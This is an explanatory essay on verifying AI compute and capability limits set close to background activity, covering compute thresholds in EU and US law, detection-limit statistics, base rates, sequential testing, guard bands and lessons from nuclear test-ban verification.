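# Verifying AI compute and capability limits set close to ordinary activity

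## What does it mean to verify a limit close to the background?

Verification means checking whether a state, company or person keeps to a limit set by a treaty or law. This is easy when nothing lawful resembles a breach, but hard when lawful or natural activity produces most of what the instruments measure and a breach adds only a little. A small underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and a factory that exceeds its pollution permit adds to haze that traffic and neighbouring factories also produce. Several of the limits that governments have set for artificial intelligence (AI), or that researchers have proposed, are hard to verify for the same reason.

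### A data centre that may run a model but not train one

A limit might allow the operator of a data centre, a building full of specialised chips, to run AI models but not to train them. During training, which produces the model, the chips process enormous amounts of text or other data, compare the model's predictions with the data, and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The finished model is then used for inference, which means computing answers to users' requests without changing the weights. Training and inference run on the same chips and consist mostly of the same multiplications and additions.

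Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total for a job to the distance a car has covered; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. People write these large totals as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a one followed by twenty-five zeros. Answering one user takes far less compute than a training run. But a popular model serves hundreds of millions of people, and the same article puts the accumulated inference of such a system at up to several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than its training compute, the total number of operations used to make the model. The permitted work in the building may therefore use far more compute than the forbidden work.

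The case is close to a real proposal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that regards AI far smarter than humans as an extinction risk. Under the treaty, chip monitoring starts by distinguishing inference on existing models from training new ones. They deliberately leave inference unrestricted, and want the halt in place before anyone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running. They argue that after that point, controls would have to cover inference too and would be far more invasive.

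Suppose the verifier, the party that checks compliance, has a meter on the building's power supply. Nearly all the power it records goes to serving customers' requests, and the rest goes to maintenance and hardware testing. All of this is background. If the operator secretly trains a model, the training is an excess over the background. This excess may not raise the total, because an operator whose chips are already busy can turn away some customers and use the freed capacity for training. The excess is then the computation that no customer's request accounts for.

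A verifier can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, as when a news event doubles the traffic one evening and the test flags the surge as training. It can also miss a violation, as when an operator trains a little at a time during quiet hours and the test flags nothing. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that a test flags, and the detection rate is the share of real violations that it flags. A more sensitive setting usually raises both, so neither is very informative alone. Test design also depends on the detection limit, which is the smallest excess that a method finds with a stated reliability, and the base rate, which is how common violations are among the cases checked. When nearly everybody complies, most alarms can be false even if the test is good. Verifiers can make fewer errors by taking reference recordings, which are measurements of permitted activity,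 and comparing later readings with them.

A correct alarm does not establish who did what. The building may rent chips to forty tenants, one of whom trained a model without the operator's knowledge. Or an engineer may have fine-tuned an existing model (given it a little extra training for a particular task), which the rule may or may not forbid. Establishing the source of an excess is called attribution, and it often needs quite different evidence from detection, such as contracts and access logs rather than meter readings. Somebody then has to decide whether the evidence justifies a fine, an inspection or the end of a treaty, and that decision depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the readings.

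### Far above, near and below

The difficulty of verification depends a good deal on the size of the limit relative to the background. Suppose the building holds 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that policy writers often use as a yardstick, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about two-fifths of its rated speed in a common number format. The building then performs about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP a day, or 10²⁴ a month, all of it lawful inference.

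A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run is far above that background. A run that size would occupy the whole building for about eight years, so the verifier can count the chips and hardly needs to measure how they are used. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is close to the background, because a run that size equals a month of the building's entire work. Customers would notice if the operator turned them all away to finish the run in a month, but they might not notice if it diverted about 8 per cent of the chips and took a year.

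A limit of 10²² operations lies below the background. The building performs that many in seven hours, so an operator who spreads the run over a month needs only 1 per cent of the chips. Customer demand usually varies by more than that between a weekday and a Sunday. Measuring the total more accurately would not help, because the uncertainty comes from customer demand. The verifier has to either find a property that distinguishes training from inference or account for every operation the chips perform.

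How close a limit is to the background depends on the ordinary activity around it as well as on the number. A building with 100,000 such chips can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, so the limit that was trivial to check is close to the background there.

### The lines in law and the lines in proposals

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a duty or a prohibition applies. Thresholds appeal to lawmakers because developers can estimate before training how much compute a model will use, and because that amount rises roughly in step with what models can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends them only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and current laws mostly use them that way.

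The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), and the Commission may also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. An amendment of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not the duties for the largest models, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes.

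Few people still defend the 10²⁵ threshold. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to spare local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the number on its own authority, but in April 2026 it had still not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

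The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold anywhere, imposing reporting duties above that level. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but California, New York and Illinois all define a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to developers above the same threshold. It has not become law, and in November 2026 one of its two lead sponsors proposed that it leave stronger state laws in place (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade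 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The three state laws allow training above 10²⁶ but require developers who do so to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as leaving companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. A developer breaks such a law by crossing the threshold without meeting these duties, so the verifier must first detect any model above the threshold that its developer has not declared.

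Compute totals also differ in what they include. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage on broad data. New York's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European total also includes the computation used to generate artificial training data. The same model can therefore exceed a threshold under one counting method but not another.

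The MIRI draft is a prohibition, and its limits are much lower. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together, about $500,000 worth in 2025. On the assumptions used above, sixteen chips would need about eighteen days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴, so the cap gives good protection against the banned runs but very little against the monitored ones. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. However, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bans on superintelligence among the ideas with emerging bipartisan support.

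### How a line at the frontier becomes routine

Lawmakers set the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds to catch a few exceptional models. The first model above 10²⁶ in the records of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, about sixteen months after the Biden order. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. In July 2026, Mondaq still described the number as "only a handful". That isn't an exact count, but it fits the low scenario better than the projection of 30.

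Below that, there are already many models. Epoch AI lists 33 above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a minimum because its newest entries date from mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research centre GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. At 10²³ FLOP, the threshold in the Commission's guidelines for counting a model as general-purpose, The Stack reported at least 201 models in July 2025 and another 126 possible ones. The range that the MIRI draft would monitor is therefore ordinary for the industry. Even its outright ban would cover models the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

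When many models are close to a legal threshold, a modest error in estimating a model's compute can change whether it counts as above or below. Of the 33 models that Epoch places at or above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, six are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵. For one of these, Inflection-2.5, the developer's own statement implies 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Epoch places it at the threshold only because it outperforms a predecessor that reportedly used 10²⁵. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch cannot rule out that they are above it. When developers disclose too little, Epoch often infers compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

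A regulator could raise the threshold so that it covers fewer models, which Epoch AI presents as the alternative to coping with a large number of them. But models below the higher threshold may still be dangerous. The California Legislature warns in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that pace, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and a run of that size would fall below the lower threshold of their own treaty. They propose to restrict research on algorithms for this reason. Without some restriction of this kind, ordinary computing use rises towards any fixed limit, while the computation needed for dangerous abilities falls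 into the range of ordinary use.

### Limits on what a model can do and on what it produces

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and abilities do not always grow steadily with it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that small early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that the ability then appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A capability threshold instead ties the duty or prohibition to the dangerous ability itself. Order 14110 included such wording alongside its compute threshold, describing models that could pose a serious risk by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

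To check a capability limit set close to the background, a verifier has to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model's help than without it. The background is everything a novice can already do with textbooks, a search engine and older models, which may be quite a lot for some steps of a dangerous task. The result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. If testers put too little effort into elicitation, a dangerous model will score low enough to seem safe.

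An output threshold limits how often, or in what amount, a deployed model produces a given kind of output. The closest rule in force is the European ban on "nudifier" systems, which providers have had to follow since 2 December 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems built to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that providers put on the market without reasonable safety measures against making such images. The ban sets no numerical limit, and few legislators would want to specify a tolerated rate. But "reasonable" measures will let some of these images through, and a regulator who wants to judge the measures has to find out how many. The background is all the lawful images that look similar, from swimwear advertising to images of adults who consented, and the image alone doesn't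 show whether someone consented. Suppose a service makes ten million images a day and one in a million breaks the rule. A filter that wrongly flags one lawful image in a thousand would raise about ten thousand false alarms a day, compared with ten actual violations.

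## How small an excess can a measurement detect?

People who measure faint radioactivity worked out the basic arithmetic of small excesses, and it applies to other measurements with some changes. A radiation detector registers a count for each particle or ray it catches. It registers some counts even when the sample is clean, because cosmic rays, building materials and the detector itself contribute. Suppose this background averages 100 counts an hour. An inspector puts a water sample from a nuclear plant in the detector for an hour and gets 115 counts. The extra 15 may come from the plant or be due to chance.

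For a long time laboratories had no common way to decide how small an excess a measurement could detect. In 1968 Lloyd Currie, a chemist at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applied eight published definitions of "detection limit" to one simple measurement. The results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, according to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*. The scheme he proposed instead is now the internationally accepted one, according to *Limits of Detection and Quantification in Analytical Chemistry* (2019).

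### The critical level and the detection limit

Independent events that occur at a steady average rate follow a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the typical scatter around the average, is the square root of the average. Hourly counts that average 100 therefore scatter by about 10. The inspector does not know the background exactly, so she also counts a clean sample for an hour and subtracts the result. The variances of the two counts (the squares of their standard deviations) add. If the plant released nothing, the difference averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(2B), where B is the average background count. For B = 100 that is about 14.

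Currie's critical level, C, is the reading above which the inspector declares an excess. At counts this high the Poisson distribution is close to the normal bell curve, in which only 5 per cent of values are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent therefore requires

C = 1.645 × √(2B) ≈ 2.33√B

For B = 100 the critical level is about 23, and the inspector's 15 extra counts are not significant.

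The detection limit, D, is the true excess that she will find 95 per cent of the time. It has to be well above C. If the true excess is exactly 23, the readings scatter around 23 and about half of them fall below the critical level. A true excess also adds scatter of its own, which raises the variance from 2B to 2B + D. For only 5 per cent of readings to fall short,

D = C + 1.645 × √(2B + D)

Moving C to the left and squaring both sides gives an equation in which C² cancels against 1.645² × 2B. What remains is

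D = 1.645² + 2C ≈ 2.71 + 4.65√B

For B = 100, this is about 49. A measured excess above 23 counts is significant, but the inspector can rely on finding a violation only if it actually adds 49 counts or more.

People often confuse the critical level with the detection limit. A reading of 30 is significant even though it is below the detection limit. The *Multi-Agency Radiological Laboratory Analytical Protocols Manual* (2004), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued with seven other agencies, tells laboratories never to compare a reading with the detection limit. The opposite mistake is to quote the critical level as the smallest excess a method can find. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Method Detection Limit* defines the method detection limit as the lowest reading that a laboratory can distinguish from a clean sample with 99 per cent confidence. Despite the name, this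 is a critical level, and the method would miss about half of the samples whose true concentration was exactly at that level.

A reading below the critical level does not prove that the plant released nothing. The inspector's 15 extra counts are compatible with any true excess from zero to about 39. She should record the 15, and should record a negative number if she gets one, because many readings that are inconclusive alone can be conclusive when combined. *Lower Limit of Detection*, Currie's 1984 manual for the NRC, describes an international comparison of seawater measurements in which several laboratories reported only "not detected" or "less than" some value. Only eight of the fifteen results could be averaged, and the average was too high because the negative readings were missing. The true value was practically zero.

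### Better knowledge of the background

Part of the scatter comes from the clean sample. If the inspector has counted clean samples for many hours, she knows the average background almost exactly, and only the scatter of the new reading remains. The critical level then falls to 1.645√B and the detection limit to 2.71 + 3.29√B, or 16 and 36 for B = 100. Good reference recordings can therefore reduce the detection limit by a little over a quarter here, and never by more than about 30 per cent. Even with zero background, the detection limit is about three counts, because a source that averages three counts an hour will produce none in 5 per cent of hours.

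NRC recommends the simple version of the formulas for backgrounds of 100 counts or more. With an average background of 0.7 counts, the nominal 5 per cent false-alarm rate is above 25 per cent. The square root is also valid only if events are independent and the average rate is steady. When the background itself rises and falls, a laboratory has to measure the scatter in the background directly, which NRC says takes at least 20 repeated measurements of clean samples.

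A data centre's background is unsteady in this way. The building with 1,000 chips in the earlier example performs about 3.5 × 10²² operations a day. These are not independent events, because many customers arrive at once and each request sets off an enormous number of operations. √B would give a scatter of a few parts in a trillion, which is far too small, so the verifier has to replace it with the standard deviation seen in practice. Suppose daily totals vary by 5 per cent and the operator has spare chips, so that secret training adds to the total. A verifier who compares one day with one reference day then gets a critical level of 12 per cent and a detection limit of 23 per cent, or about 8 × 10²¹ operations.

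Longer measurement makes a limit on the rate of an activity easier to check, but a limit on a fixed amount gets harder to check if the operator spreads the work over more days. If the days vary independently, comparing 30 days with 30 reference days reduces the detection limit to about 4 per cent of the total. But that total is 30 times larger than a single day's, so the smallest detectable amount rises to about 4.4 × 10²² operations. A secret run of 10²² operations would be detectable if the operator finished it in one day, but would fall below the detection limit if it took two.

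### Errors that do not average out

The scatter discussed so far is random error. It makes some readings too high and others too low, so it shrinks relative to the total as measurements accumulate. Quadrupling the counting time halves the relative error. Systematic error pushes every reading the same way. If the inspector believes the background is 100 counts per hour when it is really 105, every hour of counting adds another five counts that look like a release from the plant.

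Currie suggests allowing for a background estimate that is wrong by up to 5 per cent. The critical level has to rise by 5 per cent of B, in case the true background is higher than the estimate. The detection limit rises by twice as much, because the true background may be lower than the estimate, and a real excess then also has to make up that shortfall. The table applies this allowance to the case where the only random error is in the new reading.

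| Background counts | Detection limit as a share of background, random error only | The same, if the background estimate may be 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 3.3% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 10% |

Beyond about 1,000 counts, the systematic uncertainty is larger than the statistical uncertainty. Counting a thousand times longer only halves the detection limit, and no amount of counting takes it below 10 per cent.

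Systematic errors must themselves be detected, and this takes repeated measurement. Currie calculates that it takes about 15 observations to notice a bias as large as the random error of a single measurement, and 47 to notice an extra source of random scatter of that size. These figures assume that the verifier has a trustworthy reference for comparison. In a data centre, last year's traffic may be a poor guide to this year's, and the operator may have an interest in corrupting the reference recordings. If the operator was already training secretly when the verifier recorded the baseline of "permitted" activity, subtracting that baseline removes the violation from every later reading. A more precise meter cannot correct this, so the verifier needs a different kind of evidence about what the chips were doing when the baseline was recorded.

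### How many flags are real

Currie's two error rates are the probability that a test flags a compliant operator and the probability that it misses a violating one. A verifier who has flagged an operator needs to know how likely it is that this operator violated the limit, which also depends on how common violations are (the base rate). Currie knew of methods that use base rates and how serious each kind of mistake is, but set them aside because chemists seldom know either.

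Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 cases, of which 1 in 100 is a violation, with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The test flags 95 of the 100 violators. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 compliant operators. Only 95 of the 590 flags are real, which is 16 per cent. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation for any base rate p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f:

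share of flags that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Of the 9,410 operators the test does not flag, only five are violators, so a clean result reduces the probability of a violation from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. These figures assume that violations are as large as the detection limit. An operator who knows the detection limit can keep a violation below it, and the detection rate is then much lower than 95 per cent.

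The same effect appears in quality control. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, describes a factory in which 10 of every 100 resistors are outside the permitted range. Its inspection rejects 16 of the 100, including seven that are good. The factory accepts this waste because only about 1 per cent of the resistors it ships are then faulty. A regulator who treated each such rejection as proof of a violation would be wrong nearly half the time.

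The verifier can reduce false alarms by raising the critical level. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and an unchanged detection rate, about 91 per cent of those flagged would be violators. But for B = 100, the critical level would rise from 23 to 44 and the detection limit from 49 to 71. Alternatively, the verifier can keep the first test and give everyone it flags a second one. If the second test is equally good and its errors are independent of the first test's, 78 per cent of those who fail both are violators, and the verifier still catches 90 of the original 100. Independence is hard to achieve, because repeating the measurement with the same wrong baseline mostly repeats the same mistake. The second test should therefore use a different instrument or a different kind of evidence.

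### Looking again and again

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent applies to each test, so a verifier who tests every day for a year will get about 18 false alarms from an operator who never breaks the rule. False alarms also add up when an analyst searches one measurement in many places. Currie's example is a gamma-ray spectrum, a chart in which each radioactive substance produces peaks at its own energies. An analyst who looks for peaks at 200 positions will find, on average, ten that are not there.

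In 1977 the International Atomic Energy Agency sent about 200 participants a simulated spectrum with 22 barely detectable peaks. The participants found between 2 and 19 of them, and some reported as many as 23 false ones. The best results came from people who inspected the chart by eye. Everyone had the same data, so the differences came from how they analysed it. A stated detection limit therefore depends on both the instrument and the method of analysis.

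The simplest correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 tests at 5 per cent, each test's false-alarm rate can be only about 0.05 per cent. Currie applies the same correction to missed violations and finds that the critical level and the detection limit both roughly double. For B = 100, they become about 46 and slightly over 100, so a violation would have to double the reading before the verifier could reliably detect it.

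This correction requires the verifier to fix the number of tests in advance, and it treats each day separately even though a small, steady violation affects every day's measurements. If the verifier instead tests the running total at the usual 5 per cent level every evening, random variation will eventually push the total over the threshold even if the operator complies.

Sequential tests deal with both problems. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War so that inspectors could stop testing a batch as soon as they had enough evidence. The verifier keeps a score that starts at 1. After each reading, she multiplies the score by the probability of that reading if there is a violation of a specified size, divided by its probability if there is none. Suppose the background is known to average 100 counts a day and the suspected violation would add 20. A day with 120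 counts multiplies the score by 6.5, and a day with 100 divides it by about 6. The verifier raises the alarm when the score reaches 20. Two days with 120 counts are enough to trigger it, even though an excess of 20 counts a day is well below the one-day detection limit of 36.

The 5 per cent guarantee holds whenever she decides to stop. If the operator complies, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the expected amount never changes. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, he could play until he reached 20 dollars and expect a profit, which is impossible in a fair game.

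The test has two weaknesses in long-term monitoring. After a month of compliance, the score is so close to zero that a new violation would take about another month to raise it to 20. Verifiers can avoid this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but they then lose the lifetime guarantee and have to choose an alarm level that gives a tolerable average time between false alarms. The test also depends on the assumed background being accurate. If the true average is 110 rather than the assumed 100, a compliant operator's score tends to grow by about 6 per cent a day and will eventually cause a false alarm.

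### Guard bands and who bears the doubt

Many laws permit some amount and forbid more. When a reading is close to the legal limit, the true value could be on either side of it. The simplest rule is to act whenever the reading exceeds the limit. OIML calls this shared risk because both parties bear the consequences of errors. For a reading very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50 per cent.

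A guard band is a gap between the legal limit and the reading at which the verifier acts. Police use one to enforce speed limits. In OIML's example, the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding, police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. The public bears the risk of error, since some drivers who really were doing 104 km/h will go free. OIML calls this guarded rejection and says authorities often choose it when they want clear evidence before penalising someone.

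Its other example is nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to make animals grow faster. Some animals produce it naturally, so regulators set a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory added nandrolone to ten clean samples at about that level and found that its measurements scattered by 0.20. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the scatter, so the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence is 1.83 instead of 1.645, and the laboratory treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 or above. A suspect sample then goes to a confirmatory test.

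Guarded acceptance instead puts the gap below the limit. The operator passes only if the reading is far enough below the limit to make a violation unlikely, so doubtful readings count against the operator. An international standard for checking manufactured parts uses this rule by default, with a gap of two standard deviations, which keeps the chance of passing a bad part to at most 2.3 per cent. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the UK's accreditation body for laboratories, includes worked examples of rules that set a maximum probability of false acceptance. How large that probability should be depends on how much harm a false acceptance or a false rejection would do.

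Either rule works well when the gap is small compared with the limit, but it isn't small when the limit is close to the background. Suppose the law permits a true excess of up to 20 counts at the detector with B = 100. Under guarded acceptance at 95 per cent confidence, a plant passes only if its reading is at least 3 counts below the background, so a plant that releases nothing would fail more than half the time. Under guarded rejection, the inspector acts only above an excess of about 46, so a plant that releases twice the legal amount would escape about two times in three. Changing the guard band reduces one of these errors only by increasing the other, and reducing both requires a better measurement. Some permits under American water law set discharge limits below what the approved methods can detect. EPA convened a committee of environmental groups, laboratories, industry and others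 on this problem, and it deliberated for two and a half years before reporting in December 2007.

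## How have regulators checked limits where nature supplies most of the signal?

Governments have argued since the late 1950s about whether anyone could verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, mainly because earthquakes produce similar seismic waves. The US Geological Survey estimates that the world has about 1,300 earthquakes a year between magnitude 5 and 6, about 13,000 between 4 and 5, and about 130,000 between 3 and 4. A one-kiloton test (equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb) registers at roughly magnitude 4 in hard rock. A verifier who wants to catch tests one magnitude unit smaller, which produce a tenth of the ground motion, has to sort through about ten times as many earthquakes.

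### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to design a monitoring network. They proposed 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten on ships. To tell explosions from earthquakes, they relied heavily on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every station first records a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. Even with this network, the experts expected that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. American tests that October produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so an explosion of a given yield corresponded to a smaller earthquake. Smaller earthquakes are much more common, and the first movement of a weak signal is easily lost in the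 noise.

Western governments proposed inspections, in which a team would travel to the source of a suspicious tremor and look for radioactivity, drilling equipment or disturbed ground. The United States at one stage wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but had come down to seven by February 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three in December 1962, believing that American negotiators had hinted they would accept that number. He regarded anything more as a licence to spy, while President Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept fewer than seven.

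The number of inspections they were arguing about probably mattered less than the number of tremors seismologists could not explain. Suppose there are 70 unexplained tremors in a year and the inspectors choose among them at random. If one of the 70 is a test, three inspections have a 4 per cent chance of reaching it and seven have a 10 per cent chance. If ten are tests, the chance of reaching at least one is 37 per cent with three inspections and 68 per cent with seven. Inspectors would do better than this because they would pick the most suspicious tremors first. But if better seismology cut the unexplained tremors from 70 to 10, three inspections would have a 30 per cent chance of reaching a single test, three times the chance with seven inspections among 70.

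Neither side changed its position, and in August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that left out underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty covers the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the German foreign-policy institute SWP. Natural background did not hide explosions above ground, because they spread fresh fission products that nature does not make and that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders. The treaty needed no inspections, and underground testing continued.

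### Two magnitudes for one event

Seismologists developed a much better test in the 1960s, using recordings from a new worldwide network of standard instruments. They measure the size of each event in two ways. The body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from fast waves that pass through the Earth's interior and shake the ground about once a second. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes from waves that travel along the surface and take about 20 seconds per cycle. An explosion is small and sudden, so it puts little energy into these slow waves. An earthquake with the same mb breaks a larger area of rock over a longer time, and its surface waves can be ten times stronger.

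The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which runs a monitoring network for the 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear explosions, uses this difference to screen events. In simplified form, it sets an event aside as an earthquake if

Ms > mb − 0.64

A seismic event with a body-wave magnitude (mb) of 5.0 and a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of 4.8 is treated as an earthquake. If its Ms were 3.9, it would remain a possible explosion. The CTBTO moved the threshold to its current position after North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests produced unusually strong surface waves for explosions. Depth rules out many more candidates, because nobody can bury a bomb 20 kilometres down.

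The comparison of magnitudes works because it uses a property on which earthquakes and explosions differ, so the verifier does not need to know how many earthquakes to expect in a region. It works poorly for small events, because their slow waves disappear in the noise, and the CTBTO does not apply its screening below an mb of 3.5. For smaller events, seismologists compare compressional waves, which squeeze the rock, with shear waves, which move it sideways. Explosions tend to produce relatively strong compressional waves. This comparison needs stations fairly near the source. It also needs reference recordings from the same region, because the rock the waves pass through alters the ratio between the two types.

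The method can settle a case quickly when the signal is strong. On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the event's recordings resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of earlier tests. Weak signals have misled experienced analysts. In 1997, the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test (Polish Institute of International Affairs, PISM, 2026).

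### How a correct reading gave the wrong yield

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Explosions of that size are easy to detect and recognise, so the later dispute was only about their size.

Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude with a formula that they fit to explosions of known yield. Nearly all the known yields available to the Americans came from Nevada. A standard fit for Nevada, with the yield Y in kilotons, is

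mb = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

The main Soviet site was near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where a later fit gives

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

The formulas differ because the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs part of the fast waves, while the old, cold rock under Semipalatinsk transmits them well. A lawful Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would have an mb of about 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

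American officials subtracted a correction for the known bias but disagreed for years about its size. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. Outside seismologists thought the correction was too small. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with compliance with the 150-kiloton limit. The error was systematic, like the inspector's wrong background estimate in the previous section, so recording more Soviet tests would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

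Random error added to the dispute. Estimates from fast waves alone could be wrong by a factor of about two, and if a country tests right up to a limit, about half of its tests will appear to exceed it even when the estimates are unbiased. The negotiators had foreseen some of this. They agreed in 1974 that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, and they wrote an exchange of geological data and past yields into the treaty so that each side could calibrate its formula for the other's sites. But the exchange was due only after ratification, and the treaty was stuck in the Senate, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", as Michael Krepon puts it in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, so the data that could have helped resolve those arguments stayed secret.

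The limit became verifiable when the two governments let each other's scientists calibrate their measurements at the test sites. In a joint experiment in 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The Americans lowered a cable into the ground close to the device. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing gives the yield to within about 30 per cent, without any assumption about rock thousands of kilometres away. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to make such measurements at planned tests above 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force that December. By then each country had conducted roughly another 300 underground tests, according to SWP.

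### Xenon from tests and from medicine

Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but a chemical explosion sends out the same waves as a nuclear one. Monitors therefore sample the air for radioactive xenon as proof of fission. A nuclear explosion makes several forms of this gas, and because xenon hardly reacts with anything, some of it can seep through cracks in the rock and drift for thousands of kilometres.

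Here the background comes from industry. Hospitals use a short-lived radioactive substance, technetium-99m, for tens of millions of scans a year. Manufacturers obtain it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then dissolving the uranium, which releases xenon. A one-kiloton nuclear explosion produces about 10¹⁶ becquerels (decays per second) of xenon-133, the most useful form. If a thousandth of that leaks out, the release is about 10¹³ becquerels, about as much as the dirtiest medical isotope plants have emitted in a single day.

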